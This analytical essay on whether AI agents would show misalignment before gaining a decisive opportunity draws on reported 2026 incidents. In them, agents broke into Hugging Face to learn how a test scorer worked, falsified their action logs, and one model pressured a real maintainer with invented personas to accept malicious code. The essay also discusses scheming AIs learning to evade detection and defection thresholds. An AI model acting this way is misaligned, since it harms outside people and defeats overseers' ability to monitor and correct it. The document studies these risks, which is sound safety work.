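On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Over the next days they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

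Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI to explain how the company learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore stopped the attack before OpenAI, which oversaw the agents, knew about it. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

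Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

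The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

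This fits the definition of defection, because the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions and did so for another aim. But that aim mattered only until the evaluation ended, so they had little reason to wait months for a better opportunity. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of how an agent with longer-term aims would behave.

At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. Every stated reason METR found was to fool the scorer rather than the staff, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator. The false entries METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and METR can't rule out that it missed less obvious ones.

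The investigation also found that some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own problem, because the results would help the other agents. These agents shared an aim with the rest and ran in the same few days, and the others sometimes pressured them. Holding back for a successor that nobody has trained yet would require far more of an agent. But the finding shows that agents don't always put their own success first, which weakens any argument that assumes they do.

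A few agents refused to take part. According to OpenAI, some read the message board, called the activity unethical and left, while others took destructive steps to stop the group from transferring private data. So instances of similar models didn't all act the same way when given similar information.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope, provided free computing credits and could redact non-public information. The researchers had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It was outside their scope to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what an overseer worried about decisive opportunities would most want to know.

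### Slow repairs

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It now monitors the chains of thought in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

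OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing about this incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. If that is right, a developer can substantially reduce such behaviour without changing the model, though such tests can't show what the model would do with a decisive opportunity.

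Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In the first repair, in early July, its staff treated the problem as an outage and a set of exposed credentials, and fixed those. They didn't address the agents' conduct, and the message board returned as soon as the service did. In the authority example, an overseer who waits one period learns the agent's type and acts on it. Here, one team had part of the information for weeks, but the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations didn't understand what it meant.

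### AISI's 122 runs

At the end of the same month, AISI had a smaller incident. It tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

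The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine. By the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates, nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28 percent, so these models may have behaved better or may just have had fewer chances to fail.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also left notes and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, which some of them found and used. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially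 deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so.

The actions ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the people it had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and begun introducing live monitoring and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

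Discovery took about three days at AISI, compared with more than two months from the first note to the alert at OpenAI. But neither organization had been monitoring the agents' conduct during the runs. A general security check at AISI happened to catch one consequence of what an agent was doing, and an agent that kept its traffic ordinary might have gone on longer.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before the public learned of them. A few days after the disclosure, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described findings from AISI and a second testing organisation,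 including some successful attempts on outside systems.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew

AISI couldn't tell at first whether Mythos 5 understood that it was attacking real people. It called them "personas" during the attack. If it sincerely believed they were part of the exercise, the attack was a mistake rather than a defection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reports AISI's attempt to find out.

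Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a written summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code, added information to it, and let the model continue with simulated responses so nothing it did could reach the real internet. They chose from 16 additions, which all suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

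After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Most other models showed the same gap to some extent. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would hurt real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked in these tests, possibly because it recognised more often that it was in an alignment test. In runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered possible harm only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model.

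Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

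Whether this counts as knowing what it was doing is partly a matter of definition. For an overseer, it matters more that the model's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its conduct. A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 about attacking strangers might have concluded that it was safe. The model need not have been hiding anything, since its training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Premise 4 can therefore hold even if the model is not waiting for a chance to defect.

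An agent that has persuaded itself that its actions are acceptable is also harder to monitor, because its reasoning contains fewer signs of misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. OpenAI is confident that reading chains of thought would have exposed its agents, and it may be right, because many of them wrote plainly that they were doing something unauthorised.

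### Eight models in 100 scenarios

The same researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly specified target, to see how common such attacks are. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the reasons it gave when it stopped before that point.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping |
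|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both attacked 0 percent of the time, so an overseer who saw only that rate couldn't tell them apart. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, and it might well attack more often if attacking were easier. Its restraint depends on the odds of success, as in the two-step model, and doesn't require a long-term plan.

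A model's beliefs about its situation could distort these rates. A model that thinks its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back, so its rate may be too high. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent rate hard to interpret. The rate may instead be too low if a model thinks someone is testing its alignment, because it then has more reason to behave.

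That distinction helps reconcile the incident with Anthropic's blackmail study. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it wrote that it was in an evaluation, while Mythos 5 used the idea of an exercise to justify carrying on. A model may behave well if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but hack if it thinks the test is only a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, so good behaviour put on for the testers probably doesn't explain its 60 percent rate.

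Still, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was simulated.

### Estimating the early-defection rate

An agent that will break into a company to pass a test might well misuse a decisive opportunity too, if that also helped it pass. If so, some unsafe agents showed that they were unsafe while people could still stop them, and $d$ is above zero. In all of these incidents the overseers could still end the runs, even when agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so none of the opportunities was decisive. OpenAI and AISI used the time to change their monitoring and evaluations, and OpenAI also changed its training.

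It is much harder to say how far above zero $d$ is. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a small number of models and influenced one another, so as a sample of how different models behave, they are closer to one or two independent cases than to 700. The total number of unsafe models is also unknown, because we can't use these records to tell loyal agents from ones waiting for a better opportunity.

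Overseers can also learn more from the incidents about agents with short-lived aims than about any others. The agents involved persisted with very hard or impossible tasks and often took absurd risks for a passing score. If future unsafe agents are like this, a long trial with difficult tasks will expose most of them. If some have longer-term aims, the result will be closer to the earlier example of a mixed group.

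In the newest results, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of the attack in 60 percent of its runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. That drop could be what learning from correctable failures should achieve. But Anthropic's newer models are much better at recognising that the scenarios are a test of alignment, and AISI says it can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. As in the earlier retraining example, the change could have made the model safe or taught it to wait, and running the same scenarios again would not show which.

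## Whether decisive opportunities differ in kind or in degree

People who say that decisive opportunities differ in kind from correctable ones may mean that nobody can repair the loss, or that nobody is left who can learn from it. They may also mean that the agent's incentive reverses, so that an agent with bad aims is now better off defecting, when before it was better off complying. An agent's power usually grows gradually, so each of these claims needs an explanation of where its threshold comes from.

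### Whether people can repair the loss

Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible, as *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* points out. Some critics make a similar objection about AI. They say people probably couldn't undo its widespread use, but they couldn't undo electricity or the internet either, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify any special policy. *Irreversible loss* (2022), a chapter in a handbook of intergenerational ethics, answers the general worry that the word "irreversible" is empty by defining it more narrowly.

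"Irreversible" has several senses. A burnt log, an amputated leg and the money spent on a failed mine are all gone for good, but for different reasons. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it is only descriptive or also evaluative. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough.

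The most useful definition for an overseer treats reversibility as a scale. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines it as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does, with irreversibility at the far end. A change's position on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost. Substitution depends on whether people value the thing itself or only its function. A restored backup is as good as the database an agent deleted. If an agent overthrew a government, people might eventually build another that worked as well, but they could not replace anyone the agent had killed.

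A similar distinction appears in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review by Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025). Some researchers call a change irreversible if it can't be reversed within a timescale that people care about, while others mean that it can never be reversed, as with extinction. Of the 91 reviewed articles that relied on the concept, about three quarters never defined it. Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible in the absolute sense. Disempowerment by AI might be irreversible only in the relative sense, since people could conceivably regain control after a century, though too late for anyone who had died by then.

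Repair is therefore a matter of degree, but a process that grows smoothly can still pass a point of no return. Suppose an agent escapes to one outside machine and doubles the number of machines it runs on every day. Once people notice, they can remove it from 500 machines a day. If they notice on day 8, it is on 256 machines. It doubles to 512 the next day, they clear 500, and a day later they clear the rest. If they notice on day 9, it is on 512 machines. It doubles to 1,024 the next day, they clear 500, and 524 remain, which is more than the day before, so they never catch up.

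The agent is the same on day 9 as it was on day 8. The threshold depends on how fast the agent spreads, how soon people notice and how much capacity they have to clean it up. Ten times the capacity would give them only until day 12, while noticing a day earlier helps as much as doubling it. This makes slow detection especially dangerous, and in the incidents of 2026 detection took from days to months.

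The people clearing machines might not realise they had missed the deadline, either. On successive days the count would be 512, 524, 548 and 596, which looks more like a stalemate than a defeat. One of the studies reviewed by Buhr and colleagues describes the same difficulty in natural systems. Without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally can't tell whether it has passed a tipping point unless they remove the pressure on it and see whether it recovers.

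A small change in reversibility can also change an overseer's best decision. In the earlier authority example, granting the authority immediately was worth 2 if nobody could revoke it and 10 if the overseer certainly could. Waiting to learn whether the agent was safe was worth 9. If $r$ is the probability that the overseer withdraws the authority from an unsafe agent before it does any harm, granting it now is worth $2 + 8r$, which is better than waiting only if $r$ is above 0.875. With a possible loss of 800 instead of 80, $r$ would have to be above 0.9875. So an overseer can need a strict cutoff even if reversibility is a matter of degree.

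### Whether anyone can learn from the failure

To learn from a failure, people have to notice it, understand it and still have the power to act on it. Each of these abilities can weaken gradually. After a partial takeover, people might know exactly what had gone wrong but control only a few data centres in which to try anything else. There is still a threshold, because the lesson is of no use once nobody can correct any agent.

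That threshold applies only to what people learn from the decisive failure itself. How much they can learn beforehand is a separate question, as *Contra Collier on IABIED* explains in response to Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In its example, astronomers discover a killer asteroid so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, even though they have decades of highly relevant experience with spacecraft. Collier took the book to imply that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for current work to matter. The essay replies that the work is relevant but insufficient. The irreversibility of failure can't establish that the work is insufficient, because that depends on how hard the problem is.

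Other critics object to the phrase "first try". They argue that general AI systems already exist and that the early ones were much too weak to disempower anyone. Developers will have tried to align many such systems before they build one that could take over. That system would be better called the last try than the first, and earlier AIs would probably have helped to build it.

The two sides are counting different things. There will be many attempts to align an AI before the first decisive opportunity, but none in which a failure would be final. *Contra Collier on IABIED* describes these earlier attempts as chances to learn from failures on related goals that are probably easier. The attempt tested by the first decisive opportunity is the last only if it fails. If the agent leaves the opportunity alone, there will be others. With 100 decisive opportunities, each with an independent 1 percent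 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them is about 37 percent. The risk might fall over time, though, since each success would be some evidence that the method works.

### When the agent's incentive reverses

An agent's behavior can change abruptly even when its chance of success rises gradually. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025) imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. The AI will make its attempt once it estimates that chance at 23 percent, so its overseers see no attempt for 22 days and then an all-out one.

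If developers could trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its true chance was 18 percent. But if it were waiting for 99 percent, the same trick would leave it with a 94 percent chance of success. The commenter adds that developers wouldn't know the AI's threshold and would struggle to measure its estimate of its chances.

A group of agents might give more warning than one. If five agents had thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, and each tried as soon as the odds of success reached its threshold, all five would have an 86 percent chance of failing. If they did, the overseers would have had five warnings while the odds were still low. This works only if the agents' thresholds differ, and copies of one model would probably share a threshold.

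The incentive reverses only for an agent that would defect if the odds were good enough. A loyal agent would not defect at any odds. In this sense, whether a decisive opportunity differs in kind depends on whether the agent facing it is loyal, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

### Barak's case for gradual progress

Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares divide a continuous world into two parts, Before and After. He says AI capabilities have grown exponentially but without a break, and that AI systems have different strengths from humans. A model that matches a person's score on an exam may do much better or worse than that person at another task. He therefore expects different skills to pass human level at different times, with no single moment that separates Before from After. He adds that people would become more powerful too, because they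 would have AI systems to help them defend themselves and do safety research.

Barak rewrites the story of Bob, the co-worker whom the townspeople test as a mock dictator. In his version, many generations of Bobs do work that has real consequences. The early ones handle short coding tasks. Later ones work as interns, then as junior staff, and then manage teams of other Bobs. One may become the actual mayor of a town, and another may run a province, before anyone puts a Bob in charge of a country. The last step could come as a complete surprise only if all the earlier Bobs hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at their other tasks.

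Barak describes researchers as facing a series of problems $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ and having to generalise from those to $A_{n+1}$, which is only somewhat harder than the last. Some commenters thought he was generalising directly from familiar problems, such as users talking a model out of its safety rules, to the separate problem of takeover. He sees many intermediate kinds of failure between an AI that leaks private data and one that kills everyone. If alignment methods are failing to keep up, he expects the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, as capabilities have, and people to see many bad outcomes well before extinction.

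Barak predicts warnings but does not claim that people will heed them. He thinks current alignment methods will not scale and developers will not succeed by default. People may explain the failures away, much as OpenAI's staff treated the trouble in early July 2026 as an outage. In his view, a disaster would come after people had missed many chances to prevent it.

The prediction also depends on what unsafe models want. Barak finds it implausible that a model would become covert, care only about taking over the world, and identify so closely with future models that it would wait for one several generations later. Even if every copy correctly calculated when to escape, he says, some would probably get caught. If 300 copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of giving themselves away, the chance that at least one did would be 95 percent. But as with thresholds, copies of the same model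 are unlikely to be independent.

### What gradual progress leaves open

In the discussion under Barak's essay, Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. He wrote that moving smoothly from one to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them". He complained that readers keep mistaking this argument for a claim about sudden jumps in capability or a single dominant AI.

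He is right that people would still have to generalise beyond what they have tested, even if the change is gradual. A child who has only waded hasn't found out whether she can swim, however gently the beach slopes. But the need to generalise doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Another commenter observes that Barak seems to accept this need and to argue that people will be able to meet it.

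The same commenter doubts that failures will grow in small steps. Current methods make AI systems fail less often, but they don't rule out failures above a certain size. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000 can still do just as much damage per failure if it has the same access. The size of a failure therefore depends heavily on what the overseer lets the agent access. Overseers can help bring about the sequence Barak expects by extending access slowly instead of granting a great deal at once, which can break the sequence.

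A commenter named Ryan raises a more serious difficulty by asking what would happen if scheming AIs were loosely allied and learned to hide early. Let $X$ be the capability level at which such an AI can reliably avoid detection, and $Y$ the much higher level at which AIs could take over. Researchers can study only the schemers below $X$, but their methods have to work up to $Y$. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because an AI that is bad at hiding may differ in other ways from one that is good at it.

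Schemers just below $X$ would be the most informative, but researchers would miss many of them. If a new training method seemed to stop the scheming, researchers couldn't be sure whether it had removed the motive or made the AI slightly better at hiding it. Ryan suggests creating schemers whose goals are not allied, since those might take more risks or accept deals. He calls the scenario relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expects useful results from current models, even if those show that the problem gets worse with scale.

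On Barak's account, visible failures should keep growing until someone fixes the problem or disaster strikes. On Ryan's, they may grow until AIs reach $X$ and then stop, so the period just before a disaster could look like success. The 2026 incidents, in which agents attacked outside organisations and people stopped them, fit both accounts, because Ryan's also predicts that people will catch agents that are still poor at hiding.

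Another commenter agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast for that to help. He would be reassured if AIs repeatedly schemed against their own developer, took over its data centre or won its leaders' trust, and got caught before any AI could succeed. OpenAI's agents did gain administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026, but they were trying to pass a test, so this only partly matches his description.

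Barak also accuses his opponents of being anti-empirical, because they could dismiss any good result as evidence from Before. When he asked what might change their expectations, one commenter proposed either of two results. Models could achieve near-zero failure rates on tasks they are already capable of, with no deleted codebases and no lies in their written reasoning, or people could fully understand the internal workings of GPT-2 Small, an early, very simple language model. So this commenter would accept some evidence. The second result would be better evidence about whether a model is waiting for a chance to defect, because a model that was waiting could also achieve near-zero failure rates.

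### The arithmetic of two dozen changes

In his exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky gives an illustration in which two thirds of safety methods still work after six unforeseen changes. This illustration offers a way to measure how much gradual progress might help.

The outcome depends on how many of the methods people need. If six methods must all work, and each has an independent two in three chance of working, the chance of success is $(2/3)^6$, about 9 percent. If any one of five such methods is enough, the chance that all of them fail is $(1/3)^5$, about 0.4 percent.

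Both figures assume independence. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that one shared cause defeats all five methods, the risk is at least 10 percent, about 25 times the original figure, and adding more methods of the same kind won't bring it below 10 percent. A shared cause has the opposite effect when all six methods have to work. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of success rises from 9 percent to 67 percent.

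Any one of several backup monitors may be enough, but Carlsmith's solution needs all four of its steps to succeed. An AI that follows instructions in every test is still dangerous if it is faking obedience. If each step independently has a two in three chance of succeeding, the whole solution has about a 20 percent chance of working. So even an overseer with excellent backup monitors may depend on a chain of steps to give the agent safe motives.

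The illustration also assumes that all six unforeseen changes arrive too late for anyone to respond. If progress is gradual, some will arrive while people can still see what has broken and repair it. If the six changes are independent and equally disruptive, about 93 percent of methods must survive each change for two thirds to survive all six. The next table gives the chance that six necessary methods all still work if people repair whatever the other changes break.

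| Unforeseen changes that arrive too late to repair | Chance that all six methods work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 6 | 9% |

On these invented numbers, gradual progress raises the chance of success from 9 percent to as much as 67 percent. That is a large improvement, as Barak would expect, but one change at the end still leaves a one in three chance of failure, which is Yudkowsky's point.

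Ryan's scenario would move people down the table, because changes that happen after AIs learn to hide also come too late to repair, even if takeover isn't possible yet. If three of the six changes come during that period or at its end, the chance of success is 30 percent. The chance depends on how much changes after the last failure that people can see, which could be a little or a lot even if progress towards takeover is smooth.

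### One agent or many

The discussion so far has mostly treated takeover as a single event. The four types of decisive strategic advantage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* differ in how much time they leave for correction.

| Type of advantage | What it would take to disempower people | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries | None once the attempt succeeds |
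| Coordination | Several agents try together | People may be able to prevent it by keeping agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without a common plan | Little, and blocking communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without a common plan | People can deal with one case before the next |

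The example of the escaped agent shows why timing matters so much. If people notice one escape on day 8, when the agent is on 256 machines, they can clear it. If a second agent escapes six months later and they notice it equally soon, they can clear that one too, and by then they may have fixed the weakness the first one used. But if both escape on the same day, the two agents are on a total of 512 machines by day 8, and people can't catch up.

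When escapes are far apart, people can repair the damage and learn from it, which should lower the next agent's chance of success. If an agent has a unilateral advantage, people don't get that chance, because its first successful attempt is decisive. Running many copies of an AI doesn't necessarily make the situation safer. Carlsmith roughly counts AIs as one agent if they share a lineage and are working towards the same outcome in the world, so a developer running thousands of copies of one model may be dealing with a single agent.

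Agents can also act at about the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith mentions a war or a natural disaster, which could improve the odds for many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to join, because they expect a share of the gains or fear that its capture would leave them worse off. He therefore thinks a short-term correlation advantage is even harder to avoid than a coordination one.

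Barak accepts that decisive opportunities could arise. If AI models were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, he grants, they could do unlimited damage, quite possibly to the point of extinction. But he expects people to see plenty of trouble first, and hopes that by then they will have good ways to measure and monitor the risk.

Time for correction helps only if people use it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that people could lose meaningful control even if no AI has a decisive advantage, because they may fail to stop a harmful process they could have stopped. In the example, this would happen if a team able to clear 500 machines a day knew about the agent on day 5, when it was on only 32, but was still waiting on day 9 for permission to start.

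## Learning about the decisive case without facing it

The only direct way for an overseer to learn what an agent would do with a decisive opportunity is to give it one. Economists have studied decisions where information comes only from acting. Their results explain why trying something small first often makes sense, and why this is harder with an agent than with a piece of land.

### Information that comes only from acting

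The original models of wild land assume that information arrives whatever the planner does. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, dropped that assumption. If people can discover what the land is worth only by developing it, the best plan is to develop at least a small part now, even though development is irreversible. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, gave a sufficient condition for the usual result, that the prospect of learning favours keeping options open.

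Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, ask how much land a planner should develop. They think the chance of learning usually depends on the size of the trial. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and clearing more of the forest reveals more. An earlier model assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. They use *waiting value* for the gain from information that arrives by itself, and *testing value* for the further gain from being able to learn by acting.

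Some invented numbers show how their model works. Preserving a whole forest for the first period loses $x$ compared with developing it. In the second period, preservation will be worth either 1 more than development or 2 less, with equal probability. A planner who expected to learn nothing would develop everything immediately. But there is a 50 percent chance that the answer will arrive by itself, and clearing land raises that chance, up to 100 percent if the planner clears it all. A planner who preserves a share $c$ for now, and keeps it later only if the news is good, can expect

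$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,[0.5 + 0.5(1-c)] - xc.$$

| Loss from preserving the whole forest for one period ($x$) | Best plan if information only arrives by itself | Best plan if clearing land also brings information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preserve everything (worth 0.15) | Preserve 80% (worth 0.16) |
| 0.3 | Develop everything (worth 0) | Preserve 40% (worth 0.04) |

The testing value is 0.01 in the first row and 0.04 in the second. When preservation is cheap, the planner gives up a fifth of the forest to learn more about the rest. When it is expensive, the planner would otherwise clear everything, but preserves 40 percent of the forest because a partial clearing offers a chance to learn. So learning by acting can either increase or reduce preservation.

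An overseer can't copy this plan with decisive opportunities. A planner who clears a fifth of a forest still controls the other four fifths, but an overseer loses control of everything if an agent successfully takes even one decisive opportunity. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier studies cases where only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information, and shows that the usual reason to hold back can then disappear. But an overseer who grants an agent irrevocable authority learns about the agent too late to use the knowledge.

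### What a reversible pilot is worth

The overseer can instead give the agent something smaller that it can take back. In the authority example, granting the authority now is worth 2 and waiting is worth $1 + 8d$, where $d$ is the chance that an unsafe agent shows itself in time. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 if the overseer only watches the agent do its usual work. Waiting is then worth 1.8, so the overseer should grant the authority now.

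Now suppose a reversible pilot would raise $d$ to 0.5, making waiting worth 5. Without the pilot, the overseer could have got 2 by not waiting, so the pilot is worth at most 3. Subtracting 1.8, the value of waiting without the pilot, would give 3.2, which is slightly too high because an overseer without a pilot wouldn't have waited.

Any damage during the pilot reduces its value. If each unsafe agent that shows itself does repairable harm of 10, the expected harm is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$, and the pilot is worth 2.5. A pilot is worth something only if it can change the decision. One that raised $d$ only to 0.12 would be worth nothing, because waiting would still be worth less than 2. The better pilot would also be worth nothing if the possible loss were 200 instead of 80, because the overseer would refuse the authority whether or not the agent passed.

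Getting $d$ to 0.5 is the hard part, because a waiting defector that knows the overseer can revoke the pilot has no reason to defect in it. Researchers have proposed several indirect ways to learn about the decisive case, and each relies on an assumption that connects their observations to that case.

### Staged permissions and simulated opportunities

An overseer that extends permissions in stages will catch agents that defect as soon as they have a modest opportunity, along with many ordinary faults. But the overseer can draw conclusions about the last stage only by assuming that it resembles the earlier ones.

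Carlsmith gives an example in which that assumption looks safe. A developer has never been able to test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. Throughout training, the AI could press a button for extra computing power, which would help with most tasks, but the developer trained it not to. To predict whether the AI will press the button when it meets its first Dolphins fan, the developer can also keep fans of three other teams out of training, then test the AI with them. If it never presses the button in those tests, there is no special reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

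Overseers could similarly predict how an agent will use each new permission and then check whether they were right. A series of correct predictions would be more useful than a clean record alone, because it would be evidence that the overseers understand the agent. But the example works only if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith also accepts that the move to a decisive opportunity may differ in important ways from every change people can study safely.

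A test can simulate a decisive opportunity, so that the agent believes it has one when it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks such tests could do much to solve the whole problem if they worked in full generality. They could expose an agent that is waiting to defect, which staged permissions can't do if the agent recognises each stage as correctable. This assumes the agent can't tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

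A simulation can be useful even if it fools only some agents. If it fools one unsafe agent in five, and those agents defect, $d$ is 0.2 and waiting is worth 2.6, which is better than granting the authority now. But the share of agents it fools will probably fall as agents become more capable. Carlsmith adds that some opportunities, such as those that depend on a lot of new technology, may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. He doesn't think people can count on this method.

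Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that believes in a fake weapon is in a different position from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail, and that an AI that is easy to fool is a different kind of AI from the one that matters. Their target is training an AI to turn down fake opportunities, and the objection seems right there. It has less force against using simulations only as tests. If an agent tries to seize control because it wrongly believes it can, the overseer learns something important, however crude the simulation, but the overseer learns little about an agent that passes.

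### Weaker agents and deliberately misaligned models

Developers can study weaker agents in much greater detail. If a model does something worrying, researchers can vary the situation thousands of times to isolate the cause, and see how different kinds of training change the behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after every change to see a summary of everything a model does across all the situations people can safely test. This could show what sort of agent a training method would tend to produce from a stronger model, if the method has the same effect on stronger models.

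Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, because they expect an AI's mind to change a great deal as it becomes a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks safety requires less than people often imagine when they picture a "seed" AI whose good behaviour has to survive its transformation into something vastly more powerful. If that transformation begins with the AI escaping from its laboratory, the AI that has to refuse to escape is the much weaker one at the start. Where developers do want more powerful successors, he would have each generation help to make the next one safe, so that no generation has to make the whole transition at once.

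Taking smaller leaps also means taking more of them. If each of ten leaps independently has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on each generation making the next leap safer.

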